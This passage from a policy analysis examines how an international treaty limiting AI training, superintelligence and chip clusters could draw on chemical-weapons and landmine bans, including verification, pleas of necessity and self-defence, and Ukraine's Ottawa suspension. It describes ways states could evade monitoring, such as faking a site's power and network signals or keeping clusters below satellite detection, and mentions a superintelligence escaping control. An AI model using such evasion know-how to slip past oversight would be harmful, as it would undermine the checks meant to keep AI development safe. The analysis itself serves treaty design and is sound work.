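Low military value makes a ban easier to accept, but it does not explain why armies have so rarely used poison gas. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, point out that militaries have judged gas favourably many times. In the Pacific during the Second World War, American forces faced Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels. Gas would have been enormously effective there, and there was no threat of retaliation in kind, yet the United States did not use it.

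Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on fear of retaliation. They think it restrains an army in the heat of war, whereas international disapproval does not. Nazi Germany killed extensively with gas but never used it against a power that could reply in kind, and Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who could not retaliate.

This disagreement matters for the absolute clause because the clause forbids a reply in kind. If fear of reprisal keeps states in line, an absolute ban makes them give up their main means of enforcing it. Price and Tannenwald argue instead that restraint began before the war, when legal and moral opposition to gas stopped armies from adopting it as a standard weapon, so in 1939 they were unprepared to use it. The Pacific case favours their account, while the Syrian case favours Scharre and Lamberth's. Both mechanisms probably operate, but only Price and Tannenwald's gives a drafter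 a reason to prefer an absolute ban.

An absolute ban also works only on things that armies have not yet adopted. Armed forces already run general-purpose models every day, so a ban on running them would come too late to keep them out of military plans. No army yet depends on superintelligence or on frontier models that have not been trained.

The taboo on gas owed much to luck. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one, and delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban would not matter. It was far from absolute, since it applied only in wars between its parties and lapsed if an outsider joined in. Germany got round the wording in the First World War by releasing chlorine from cylinders. After the war, chemical manufacturers and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win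 tariffs and budgets, and ended up frightening people into wanting a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban anyway, and delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat the 1899 agreement. That treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

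In 1915 Germany openly defended chlorine as no more cruel than artillery. By the 1980s the stigma against gas was strong enough to affect what violators said. Iraq used gas against Iran for years but admitted it only in the last year of the war, when its leaders still claimed to support the general rule against it. After the large gas attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied responsibility, which Price (2013) took as a sign that the attack had reinforced the taboo.

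### Scoring a training run, a chip cluster and a deployed model

The four tests give different results for the three things that an AI treaty is most likely to restrict.

| Test | Frontier training run | Large chip cluster | Deployed general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Low from outside, better with access to the site | High for the largest sites, low for small ones | Low |
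| Integration | Moderate; few organisations do it, but the data and methods are secret | High; one site may serve a bank and an army | Very high |
| Military value | Low in a short war, rising in a long one | High, because models run on it | High from the first day |
| Stigma | None, unless the aim is superintelligence | None | None for the model, some for particular uses |

Of the things a treaty might restrict, deployed models are the least suited to an absolute ban. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a "smart" missile may look identical to a "dumb" one, and that a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. They compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Inspectors have solved similar problems for other weapons by measuring something physical. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control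 to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, but nobody has a comparable instrument that shows what a model will do.

Inspecting deployed models is even less attractive when they are integrated into larger military networks. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the services, with AI sorting the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. A foreign inspector checking a model in that network might learn things that no nuclear power would willingly reveal.

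A chip cluster is much easier to distinguish, but it has high military value and is highly integrated. An absolute ban on large clusters would take away the computers that run the models of a state's army, along with those that its hospitals and banks use. MIRI's draft only requires parties to declare and monitor large clusters, which is easier to accept, although the duty to switch off unmonitored chips could have the same effect as a ban.

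The training run is the most promising of the three. It has an identifiable size, few organisations can carry out the largest ones, and an army can fight for some time without starting one. But training and inference use the same chips, so other states may not be able to tell when a party starts a forbidden run.

### Whether a size cap escapes the dead zone

The best reply to Vaynman and Volpe is that a cap on size applies to military and civilian AI alike, so inspectors do not have to tell them apart. They only have to find out whether a run is too large, much as the naval powers only had to estimate tonnage. Cold War treaties took the same approach by banning whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because limiting only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. Scharre and Lamberth list restrictions on chips and large-scale computing among the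 options for AI.

The small number of chip suppliers also helps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) examines how far states could enforce such limits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. States could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today even under a low cap, but they consider only technical feasibility, not whether governments would agree.

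Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the sites it has identified hold 15% of the total, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

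At full speed, a cluster at that limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 28 hours to reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations and about 117 days to reach 10^26. Real clusters run well below full speed, so the actual times might be two or three times longer. A cluster just small enough to escape the satellites could therefore break MIRI's cap within a week, but would need most of a year to reach 10^26, which the largest runs of 2025 had probably already passed. MIRI's threshold for declaring a cluster, 16 H100-equivalents, is more than 600 times smaller than anything satellites can reliably find.

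So the claim that clusters are visible and countable is right for a loose cap but mostly wrong for the strict one MIRI proposes. A loose cap will also soon become inadequate. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency MIRI cites, a cap that began at 10^26 would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over four years to hold AI abilities steady. Tracking new chips would help to enforce a strict cap if it began before a state had built up a hidden stock.

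Even at a known site, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a data centre's operator could probably fake outside signals, such as power draw and network traffic. It proposes giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the operator runs its normal, permitted jobs. Inspectors would record the outside signals from those jobs and use the record to recognise the jobs later without seeing the code. This method depends on the operator continuing to do much the same work. A country that went to war would change what it ran within weeks, and might then be least willing to let inspectors back in to make a new record.

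Research on verification that protects a site's secrets bears most directly on Vaynman and Volpe's prediction. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways of checking what thousands of AI chips have done over several months. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods would analyse a site's activity confidentially, so that a foreign government learned whether a party had complied and little else. If they worked, high integration would matter much less, because an inspection would no longer expose everything else on the site.

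The verification methods do not fully work yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and war tends to make people more loyal. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether external devices could verify every chip that lacks built-in security. Their fallback is to cut power to any chips that inspectors cannot verify, the measure an army at war would find hardest to accept.

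On this evidence, a cap on training falls less clearly in the dead zone than AI in general does. It looks more like nuclear technology, where outsiders needed intrusive access and states eventually allowed it. The resemblance is imperfect because AI can also run an army's supply system, which an enrichment plant does not do. Whether inspectors could keep their access during a war bears on the choice between process and outcome obligations.

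### Calls to ban superintelligence

Superintelligence is the one target in an AI treaty that might provoke the horror that gas did. MIRI's book and draft treaty call for a ban on it in the strongest terms, but that shows only that the ban's advocates are horrified. For superintelligence to carry a stigma, those who might build it would have to be ashamed to admit it. Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, which no company would have done if the word carried a stigma like nerve gas's.

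The Hague Declaration shows that states can ban a weapon before it exists and that later generations can build a taboo on the ban. It is an encouraging precedent in this respect, but the delegates of 1899 agreed because they expected to lose nothing by the ban, and few governments think that about advanced AI. Scharre and Lamberth note that states may be reluctant to give up a capability whose military value they do not yet know. They also trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient prohibitions on poison, and there is no similar tradition against superintelligence. The Hague ban also failed in its first major war, and a drafter who believes MIRI's warnings cannot wait for a taboo to develop through violations.

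Any stigma that developed would attach to superintelligence and would not automatically extend to exceeding the training cap. A general may agree that nobody should build a machine capable of destroying humanity and still see nothing shameful in a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a logistics model. MIRI's draft presumes that a run over the cap is an attempt at superintelligence, but a legal presumption cannot make people see the run as shameful.

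Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons are more likely to succeed when they address a weapon's intended purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind does, because technical details soon go out of date. That favours applying the absolute ban to building superintelligence and putting the numerical cap in a separate article that the parties can revise. But other states cannot observe a purpose. A government at war could describe its largest training run as a logistics model, and its enemies would have little besides the run's size to judge by.

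## Judging claims of military necessity and self-defence

A government that breaks a treaty limit during a war will usually say it had no choice. Its lawyers can base several legal claims on that statement, and treaty wording that rules out one may still allow another.

| Claim | What the state argues | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Military necessity | The rule itself lets armies do this when the fighting requires it | A rule that makes no allowance for necessity |
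| Plea of necessity | Breaking the treaty was the only way to escape a grave and imminent danger | Failing any one condition of the plea, or a treaty that excludes it |
| Self-defence | The parties never meant the treaty to stop an attacked state from defending itself | Wording or a purpose that shows they did |
| Change of circumstances | The war destroyed the basis on which the state joined | Proof that the parties foresaw such a war |

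### Rules that allow for military necessity

Article 23 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, on land warfare, contains rules with and without an exception for military necessity. Paragraph (g) forbids an army to destroy enemy property unless the act is "imperatively demanded by the necessities of war". Paragraph (a) forbids poison, with no exception. A commander who burns a village to slow an enemy's advance can therefore argue that it was necessary, but that argument is no defence for poisoning the village wells. Article 1 of the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, also has no exception for necessity.

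Some German military writers before the First World War held that extreme necessity overrode the rules of war. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected this in the Hostages Trial of 1948. It held that armies must follow the rules even if they lose the war as a result.

The same judges also applied the rule on property. In 1944 General Lothar Rendulic had laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark as he retreated, expecting a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought, with hindsight, that the destruction had been unnecessary, but they acquitted him on this charge because he had made an honest judgement based on what he knew at the time.

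An AI treaty that allowed larger training runs "where military necessity requires" would let every party use Rendulic's defence. Inspectors may be able to measure a training run, but would find it much harder to disprove a general's claim that he honestly believed the army needed it.

### The plea of necessity

Leaving necessity out of a rule does not quite finish the matter, because a state can also plead necessity under the general law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out that law in articles it completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat the rule on necessity as binding custom. Under Article 25, the plea succeeds only if all of these are true:

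- Breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril".
- It did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.
- The obligation does not exclude the plea.

The Commission's commentary describes two ways a treaty can exclude a plea of necessity. Some humanitarian conventions expressly rule out reliance on military necessity. Others do not mention it, but they plainly apply to situations in which a state is in peril, so the exclusion follows from their object and purpose. There is a good case that the Ottawa Convention excludes the plea on either basis. MIRI's draft has no wartime clause, so any exclusion would have to follow from its purpose.

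Even where a treaty leaves open the plea of necessity, a state that exceeded a training cap would struggle to meet the other conditions. It would have to show that it could not have met the danger with more shells, more soldiers or the models it already had. A model that takes months to train and install also seems poorly suited to averting an imminent peril. In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's decision to abandon its share of a dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain to arrive, but it found the ecological harm Hungary feared too uncertain. A government that expected to lose a war in two years without a larger model would have similar trouble proving that defeat was certain.

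The other parties' interests are probably the greatest obstacle to such a claim. Those parties would point out that they joined the treaty because they thought oversized training runs put everyone at risk.

### Self-defence and the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion

Self-defence gives an attacked state a better argument. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence, but its text protects that right only from the rest of the Charter. Whether another treaty limits what a state may do in self-defence depends on what the parties to that treaty agreed.

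In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered some states' argument that using such weapons would violate environmental treaties. In paragraph 30 the Court asked whether the parties had intended those treaties as "obligations of total restraint during military conflict". It did not think they could have meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence, but it said states must still take the environment into account when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

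A training cap would lose most of its effect if judges let states weigh it against military advantage. A duty to protect a river still has some effect when a commander must weigh it in this way. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP no longer sets a limit if a defence ministry may exceed it whenever it decides the benefits are great enough.

The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on how armed conflict affects treaties allow a state acting in lawful self-defence to suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, insofar as the treaty's operation is incompatible with that defence (Article 14). Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending a treaty to its own benefit. That bar offers less protection than it appears to, because both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves. Russia, for example, sent the Security Council a letter citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence,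 on the day it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

According to the Commission's commentary, however, the right to suspend does not override treaties designed to apply in armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions. The 2011 articles are not a treaty either, and Article 14 less clearly reflects existing customary law than Article 25 does.

An AI treaty that did not mention war could fall on either side of that exception. Much of it would resemble environmental regulation, with permits, thresholds, registers and reports on a mostly civilian industry. Arms control is not on the Commission's list of treaty types whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime. Environmental treaties are on it, so a treaty can stay in force during a war without imposing an obligation of total restraint.

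A plea of necessity or self-defence would probably be stronger against some of the treaty's duties than others. A ban on building superintelligence exists to prevent the destruction of humanity, and it would make little sense if it lapsed whenever two parties fought, since that is when they would be most tempted to build it. A court could reasonably find that the parties meant total restraint, even in war. The training cap serves that purpose less directly, and a government could argue that one run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP to improve its air defences did not threaten humanity. Its strongest case would be for suspending the register of chips, because an attacker could use it to locate targets.

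A drafter should therefore assume that lawyers will interpret caps, registers and reporting duties the way they interpret the environmental treaties, unless the text rules this out. Miotti's phrase "civilian or military" does not, because an army can be subject to a cap in peacetime and still claim self-defence once war begins. For any duty meant to be absolute, the drafter could add "including in the exercise of the right of self-defence" after "never under any circumstances".

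A state that gives up one means of defence keeps the others, which answers the objection some lawyers would raise that no state can sign away an inherent right. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has accepted such a bargain. Governments that reject one tend to stay out. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), a progress report that collects the positions of states outside the treaty, quotes Cuba as saying that it cannot renounce mines because of its rights under Article 51. India wants effective alternatives first. Armenia is waiting for its neighbours to reciprocate, while Azerbaijan cites Armenia's military posture. Explicit wording on self-defence would probably keep some states like these out of an AI treaty, but it would also keep out states that were planning to use self-defence as an excuse later.

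### Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention

Ukraine tested several of these arguments in 2025, when it suspended the Ottawa Convention. It had been a party since 2006, and Russia, which never joined, had been using anti-personnel mines against it since 2014. In the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, Ukrainian defence ministry lawyers writing in a personal capacity, say that Ukraine asked the other parties in 2016 and 2018 to address aggression by a non-party and got no response. Ukraine cut its reported stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, but it should have destroyed them all by 2010.

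On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. The foreign ministry's explanation, reported in Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, was mostly about self-defence. The ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had created an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and that the convention restricted Ukraine's rights under Article 51. It called the decision "necessary and proportionate", the terms lawyers use to judge whether an act of self-defence is lawful.

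Withdrawal would not have helped, since Article 20(3) would have delayed it until the end of the war. The government switched to suspension, and on 15 July parliament approved it with 299 votes from the 334 members present and none against. According to the note accompanying the bill, the government also switched because Ukraine intended to resume its obligations after the war. Ukraine's one-sentence notice to the UN cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs how states make and leave treaties.

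Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that war alone would not be enough, because the mine ban was written for war. They point instead to the collapse of the security guarantees and to Russia's alleged intention to destroy Ukraine as a nation.

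Human Rights Watch replies that Ukraine could have foreseen some war, whoever the enemy, and agreed to the ban knowing this. It also argues that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is unavailable in wartime, because Article 73 leaves aside questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. If that is correct, it may not settle the dispute, because the customary law on war and treaties would then apply. Ukraine could cite Article 14 of the 2011 articles, and the other parties would answer that the mine ban was designed for armed conflict. Under either the convention or customary law, the parties would still have to address the ban's words "never under any circumstances".

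Robert Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, is more open to Ukraine's argument. He rules out the other grounds in the Vienna Convention. Russia has not committed a material breach of the mine ban, for example, because it is not a party. He notes that no international tribunal has accepted an Article 62 plea since the Convention came into force. But he thinks the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, so a change they merely could have foreseen may still count. On that basis, a long war against a non-party that uses mines freely could arguably qualify. Kolb still concludes that Ukraine could not suspend the mine ban with immediate effect, because it had to follow a procedure that involves the other parties.

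To help avoid a similar dispute over what the parties foresaw, an AI treaty could simply state in its preamble that the parties expect some of them to fight wars, including against states that accept no limits on AI. A party could then hardly claim later that it had not considered such a war.

Other governments sympathised with Ukraine but rejected its argument. Those filing formal objections included Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Switzerland strongly condemned Russia's invasion but said that the suspension had no legal effect. In December 2025, after difficult negotiations in Geneva, the meeting of the parties found that no party may suspend the convention, so Ukraine's obligations continued. It called on Ukraine to keep engaging as a party and imposed no penalty. Two months earlier, Zavorotko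 and Plotnikov had pointed out that no existing forum had the power to rule against Ukraine.

The evidence that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines is substantial but incomplete. The first serious allegations date from 2022, around the city of Izium, and Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate them. The United States announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine in late 2024. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, lists Ukraine among the states with new use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) cites signs from several sources, including Ukrainian units' social media, that people in Ukraine are making the mines and soldiers are using them, but it says the scale is unclear and treats the violations as unconfirmed. By August 2026, Mine Action Review's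 *Ukraine* described Ukraine's conduct as the most serious violations in the convention's history, while noting that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. Ukraine had still not submitted a notice of withdrawal.

If the early allegations are right, Ukrainian forces were using the mines three years before their government claimed any legal right to do so. The absolute clause did not prevent this, but it made the use hard to justify and let the other parties reject the government's excuse within five months. If the treaty had included an exception for self-defence, those parties would have had to argue about how badly Ukraine needed the mines, and they might well have lost.

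### The five withdrawals and the timing problem

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, avoided these difficulties by leaving the convention while at peace. The exits of the three Baltic states took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) puts the remaining membership at 162. Two Pacific island states, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, joined in 2025.

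None of the five states needed the mines immediately. According to ICBL-CMC, Latvia's armed forces assessed in January 2024 whether to leave the treaty and advised against it. Their commander said that other weapons were more effective and that minefields needed constant watching. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that defending the country did not currently require withdrawal. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. When Finland's prime minister announced the withdrawal in April 2025, he said that the country faced no immediate military threat. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since indicated that they will produce mines.

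This is sensible under a clause that keeps a state bound once war begins. A party can safely wait only if it expects its warning of a war to be longer than its notice period. American officials began warning publicly about a Russian attack on Ukraine in November 2021, less than four months before the invasion. If Ukraine had given notice under the Ottawa Convention on the day of the first warning, the invasion would have come before the six-month notice period ended, and Ukraine would have remained bound. A state that wants to keep the option of using mines therefore has to leave before it knows whether it will need them.

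Long preparation times would make the problem worse for AI. Suppose a drafter added Ottawa's delay on exit to MIRI's 12 months' notice. A party that wanted a new frontier model ready for the start of a war would have to give notice, wait a year, then spend about four months building a data centre and more time training the model. It would have to give notice roughly a year and a half before a war whose date it could not know, so any serious crisis might lead parties to withdraw.

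One departure can also encourage others. Zavorotko and Plotnikov call the five withdrawals "arguably the last straw" for Ukraine, even though none of the five countries was Ukraine's enemy. If a leading AI power left a treaty on training, its rivals would probably assume it was about to train a large model.

It is less certain that the exit clause itself drove the five states out. They cited Russia, and they would have needed time to make mines and train soldiers under any exit clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires notice of withdrawal, yet it has lost no members, presumably because hardly any government wants to fight with gas. A delay on exit is most likely to backfire when parties can imagine needing what the treaty bans. With AI, they can much more easily imagine needing a larger training run than an uncontrollable superintelligence.

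### The argument from danger to the builder

Supporters of an absolute ban on superintelligence have an argument that was never available for mines. In its simplest form it goes:

1. Necessity and self-defence can justify only acts that help a state survive.
2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so building one would probably destroy the builder along with everyone else.
3. So neither necessity nor self-defence can justify building one.

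*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions that would motivate a race to superintelligence, above all that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous for the racers.

The argument is sound for a government that accepts premise (2) in full. But governments at war do accept serious dangers to their own people. Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that Ukrainians understand the harm mines do to civilians better than anyone, and that they chose mines because they thought Russian occupation would be worse. The harm from mines is limited, so this choice is much easier to defend than a gamble with superintelligence, but in both cases a government compares the danger of the weapon with the danger of going without it.

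Some invented numbers show how much depends on its beliefs. Suppose that a government thinks it has a 60% chance of being destroyed as a state if it does not build superintelligence, and a 10% chance if it builds one and keeps control. Let *c* be the chance that the machine escapes control and kills everyone, and let *K* be how many times worse the government considers that outcome than losing the state. It will want to build if

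*cK* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1 < 0.6.

If it regards the two disasters as equally bad (*K* = 1), it will accept any risk of catastrophe below about 56%. If it thinks human extinction is ten times worse, it will accept a risk of up to about 5%. MIRI would put the risk, *c*, far above both figures and so would see no case for building. A minister who thought the risk was 1% would go ahead in both cases. A minister who also believed that the enemy was about to build its own superintelligence would not expect holding back to remove the danger.

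The legal version of the argument depends less on the builder's beliefs, because a tribunal would assess the danger for itself. Under Article 25, a state cannot plead necessity if its act seriously impairs an essential interest of the international community, and human survival is surely such an interest. But a tribunal would probably hear the case only if the AI had not killed everyone, and the builder would then cite humanity's survival as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated.

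Drafters should not count on judges to rule that building superintelligence can never be a lawful means of self-defence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised that these weapons could destroy all civilisation, but it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing this finding, and the president's casting vote carried it. If the parties to an AI treaty believe that self-defence can never justify building superintelligence, they should write that into the treaty while they still agree on it.

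The argument gives much less support to an absolute cap on training. A general can accept premise (2) and still say that a run slightly over the cap will only produce a better logistics model. MIRI would answer that the general cannot know this before the run. That is a good reason to set the cap low in peacetime, but it is unlikely to persuade a general who is losing a war and who saw companies train much larger models in 2025 without disaster.

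## Writing exceptions for permitted purposes and retained quantities

A general might want to exceed a training cap to build a better logistics model, but a safety laboratory might also need to build a dangerous model to learn how to recognise one, and a government might want to study the AI systems an enemy could use against it. Drafters can permit this work and still write "never under any circumstances", as long as the exception depends on the purpose of the restricted item or the amount a state has, and not on whether the state is at war.

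Weapons treaties make these exceptions in two ways. A permitted-purpose test bans a material unless a state holds it for listed purposes, in types and quantities that match those purposes. A permitted-retention exception lets a state keep a small quantity of a banned item for a stated use, such as training people to clear mines.

### Chemicals and germs under an absolute ban

Factories make tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, including for plastics and water treatment. Germany used it as a weapon in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention absolutely bans its use as a weapon but allows its industrial use, because Article II defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

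The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. An army may therefore make a little nerve agent to test its gas masks, but not ten tonnes, because no testing programme could use that much. An inspector who found ten tonnes would not need to establish the army's intent.

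These rules still apply when a war starts. The army may keep testing masks but may not fill shells with chemical agents, however badly the war is going. The rule on tear gas even becomes stricter in war, since police may use it on rioters but Article I forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare.

The convention has much tighter rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few or no peaceful uses. A party may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and Part VI of the Verification Annex sets numerical limits.

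| Where the limit applies | Permitted purposes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year |
| The main production site, called the single small-scale facility | The same | No reaction vessel above 100 litres, and 500 litres in total for vessels above 5 litres |
| One further site for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year |
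| Other approved sites | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each |
| Laboratories that need not be declared | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each |

A tonne of sarin could kill many people, but it is far too little to fight a war with. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The limit on reaction vessels is as useful as the limit on stocks, because a party that decided to cheat could not produce large amounts quickly with the equipment at its permitted site.

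Defining weapons by purpose also covers substances the drafters never listed. In 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the convention's schedules did not then include. It still counted as a chemical weapon because no permitted purpose could justify it. The parties agreed to add Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year.

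Toxic chemicals are not discrete, which undermines part of premise (1), the claim that absolute clauses work because the banned thing is discrete, stigmatised and of limited military value. Vaynman and Volpe graded chemical technology as widely used in industry, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, yet states agreed to an absolute ban on chemical weapons, with inspectors. A footnote to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the convention as having "some narrow exemptions", which is fair for sarin, but the exemptions for chlorine are much broader. The case refutes only the part of the premise about discreteness, because the stigma and doubtful military value of gas could still explain why the ban works.

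The test has a weakness in war, because a state that was permitted to hold a dual-use material still has it when the war starts. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but like every other member, it was allowed to have ordinary chlorine. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, later found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The chlorine became an illegal weapon once someone intended it for that use, but the test had not kept it out of the government's hands before then.

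The Biological Weapons Convention has a purpose test, but no quantity ceilings or inspectors to support it. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Quantity is a poorer clue to purpose in biology than in chemistry because a small sample can grow into a large one within days.

"Protective" can also be read broadly. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how to defend against it. American officials had disagreed about whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed this. They could truthfully call the project defensive, but a rival intelligence service would have seen the United States building a germ weapon.

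### Whether the purpose test works for training runs

An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention almost word for word. Each party would undertake never under any circumstances to train an AI model, except for permitted purposes, and then only with data, methods and computation consistent with those purposes. The data and methods would correspond to the convention's "types", and the number of operations to its "quantities".

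A permitted-purpose exception could work quite well for narrow models. Suppose a carmaker declares a run to train a self-driving system. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty's staff would see the code and data of any run above 10^22 FLOP and approve in advance a set of small changes that the operator may make during the run. The November 2025 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also limit the run to techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found the carmaker training on computer code and chemistry papers instead of road footage, the mismatch with the declared purpose would be as clear as if they had found ten tonnes of nerve agent in a laboratory that tests gas masks.

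Armed forces could also benefit from this. A model trained only on radar tracks to tell drones from birds has an obvious purpose and an obvious kind of data, so a treaty could let an army train it in wartime without also permitting more general models. The line will not always be so clear, because an army could build air defence systems on top of general-purpose models, as some developers now do with driving systems.

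The test fails for general-purpose models, which are the cap's main target. Almost any text is relevant to a model meant to do everything. More computation also tends to make such a model better at every job, so no amount is clearly out of proportion to the stated purpose. If a ministry says it wants to plan convoys, a run of 10^24 FLOP will probably give it a better planner than one of 10^23, and a run of 10^25 a better one still. By contrast, more sarin does not keep making gas masks better. After training, the ministry can also use the convoy planner for cyberattacks by giving it different instructions.

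A more serious problem is that the purpose test assumes harm comes from intent. That is mostly true of gas but already doubtful for germs. In 1978, smallpox escaped from a university research laboratory in Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building. The research was peaceful, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not prohibit it.

MIRI expects superintelligence to be dangerous in the same way whatever its builders intend. The notes to the November 2025 version contrast it with blinding lasers, whose protocol bans using and transferring the weapons but not testing them or making them by accident. MIRI argues that the treaty has to prevent the accidental creation of superintelligence as well. Under a test based only on purpose, a well-intentioned safety laboratory could lawfully build what the treaty exists to prevent.

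So Schedule 1 is the part of the chemical convention to copy for large general-purpose runs. A party that wants sarin needs a permitted purpose and must stay under a tonne, whatever the purpose. An AI treaty could likewise allow a limited run above the ordinary cap for a good purpose, but set a second, absolute ceiling for everyone.

### What states have done with retained mines

The Ottawa Convention's exception for retained mines is two sentences long. Article 3(1) lets parties keep or transfer "a number of anti-personnel mines" to develop and teach techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying mines. The amount must not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Article 3(2) permits transfers for destruction.

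The treaty's text gives no figure. When states negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, they generally understood the minimum to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. Because they left that understanding out of the treaty, each party decides for itself how many mines it needs.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions uses the same formula with two changes. Article 3(6) also allows parties to keep the weapons to develop counter-measures, such as better armour. Article 3(8) requires parties to report how they plan to use the weapons they keep and how they have used them. The Ottawa Convention requires parties to report only types, quantities, lot numbers where possible, and the institutions that hold the mines.

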